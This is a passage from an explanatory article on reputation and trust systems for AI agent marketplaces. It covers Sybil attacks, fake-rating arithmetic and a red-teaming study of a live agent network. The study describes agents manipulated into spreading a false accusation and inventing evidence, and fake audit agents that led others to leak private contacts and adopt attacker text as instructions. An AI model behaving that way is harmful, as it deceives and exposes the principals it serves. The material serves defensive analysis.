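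Avoiding agents with low scores made it much harder to identify the bad ones, because nobody was collecting the evidence that would have confirmed the suspicions. On the detection scale, 1 means that the system found every agent that always answered wrongly and accused no others. Detection was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favoured those with higher scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused to deal with anyone whose score was below 0.5 or whose confidence was below 0.2. Refusing also helped them avoid many bad deals, so they were not necessarily worse off.

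In simulations, Cairn coped well with groups that praised their own members or gave everyone else zero, as long as most raters were honest. As the share of dishonest raters approached half, the system began to class almost every honest agent as untrustworthy. None of the simulations let one party add raters at will, although the paper calls Sybil attacks a fundamental threat. Cairn counts all raters alike, so Cheng and Friedman's result applies to it, and its safety depends on how hard it is to get the key needed to submit ratings.

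The short memory reduces the number of false ratings needed to form a majority. If a service gets one perfect rating a day, the total weight of its ratings never exceeds 4.9, however long it has been in business. Five false ratings of zero would lower its score from 0.72 to just under 0.50.

### When a trusted party stops being trustworthy

Flow methods assume that the parties at the start of the chain are honest. Anduin's proofs assume that an attacker owns none of the providers a buyer has already paid, but a patient attacker could become one of those providers by selling the buyer something useful. If the buyer spends $1 on a genuine service that the attacker owns, the attacker's fake customers can then pay that service too, and their money goes straight back to the attacker.

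According to the formulas, each false customer then adds $1 to the score of the attacker's other provider under the sum rule or amplified flow, and costs the attacker two fees, or 3.4 cents. A hundred would add $100 for $3.40. Amplified flow, which did best in the tests, therefore loses its protection completely in this case. Strict flow, which was the least useful rule for choosing providers, would still limit the gain from these customers to the $1 that the buyer spent.

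An honest party can also help an attacker without knowing it. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes tests on a live internal platform where more than 100 agents acted for human principals. The agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-class models. They had weeks of saved conversation history and reputations based on one another's votes.

In one test, the attacker got a well-regarded agent to post a false warning that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, including 108 from the agent that posted it. Some agents invented more evidence against the target. An agent that called the thread a witch hunt got more downvotes than upvotes. The principal of the agent that posted the warning had neither written nor approved it, and nothing on the platform connected the warning to the attacker.

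A flow method would not have stopped this, because the agent's good standing was real. In the earlier example, A chose to give X only 3 units, but an attacker who can manipulate A can get it to vouch for X up to 10, the full amount of the buyer's trust in A. That limit is still useful, since X's 1,000 false identities cannot raise it, but the buyer needs to set it at an amount it could tolerate losing if A were compromised.

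In another test, the attacker registered three agents under false identities with official-sounding names. Each contacted other agents about an invented audit and named the other two as able to confirm it. Many agents complied. One listed five of its private contacts and summarised its conversations with them, and another added the attacker's text to its own standing instructions. Some refused, and one of these remarked that "a chorus is not a credential". A flow method would probably have helped, because the three newcomers had no links to anyone their victims trusted and their agreement would have been given no weight.

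Microsoft Research reports case studies without success rates, so the case studies show that these attacks can work but not how often. True warnings spread through the same network. One agent's statement about privacy became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

### What a newcomer has to pay

These systems cannot distinguish an honest newcomer with no connections from a newly created false identity. Anduin gives the newcomer no rating until it has a customer in common with the buyer, and the tests left out any provider with fewer than two customers. The newcomer could open accounts, use them to pay popular providers and then pay itself, as an attacker would. Reaching first place in the tests cost about $10 per buyer, which an honest company might regard as advertising. But if newcomers do this, the system favours those with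 money over those with good services.

AgentValve charges an entry fee equal to the trust it grants. A newcomer that wants to accept $50 orders from strangers pays a nonrefundable $50 and can reuse that trust after each successful order. The fee means a newcomer can't profit by joining, cheating once and leaving. A deposit forfeited only after a betrayal would cost the newcomer less, but someone would have to decide whether a betrayal had occurred.

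Cairn charges no fee, but a service needs frequent ratings to stay visible. Two ratings on the same day are enough for a recommendation, but without new ratings the service loses it about two days later. At the default settings, a service that gets one rating a week never reaches the required confidence, however good its ratings are. This suits popular tools much better than a specialist with a few satisfied customers.

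A newcomer whose principal already has a good record could use that record as an introduction. Other newcomers need a buyer willing to try them before they have any ratings. The buyers in Anduin's test spent an average of $51 in 90 days, so one that set aside 5% of its budget for unrated providers could make about 250 one-cent purchases. The potential loss is small, but other buyers can see and use the resulting payments and ratings without sharing the cost, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to go first.
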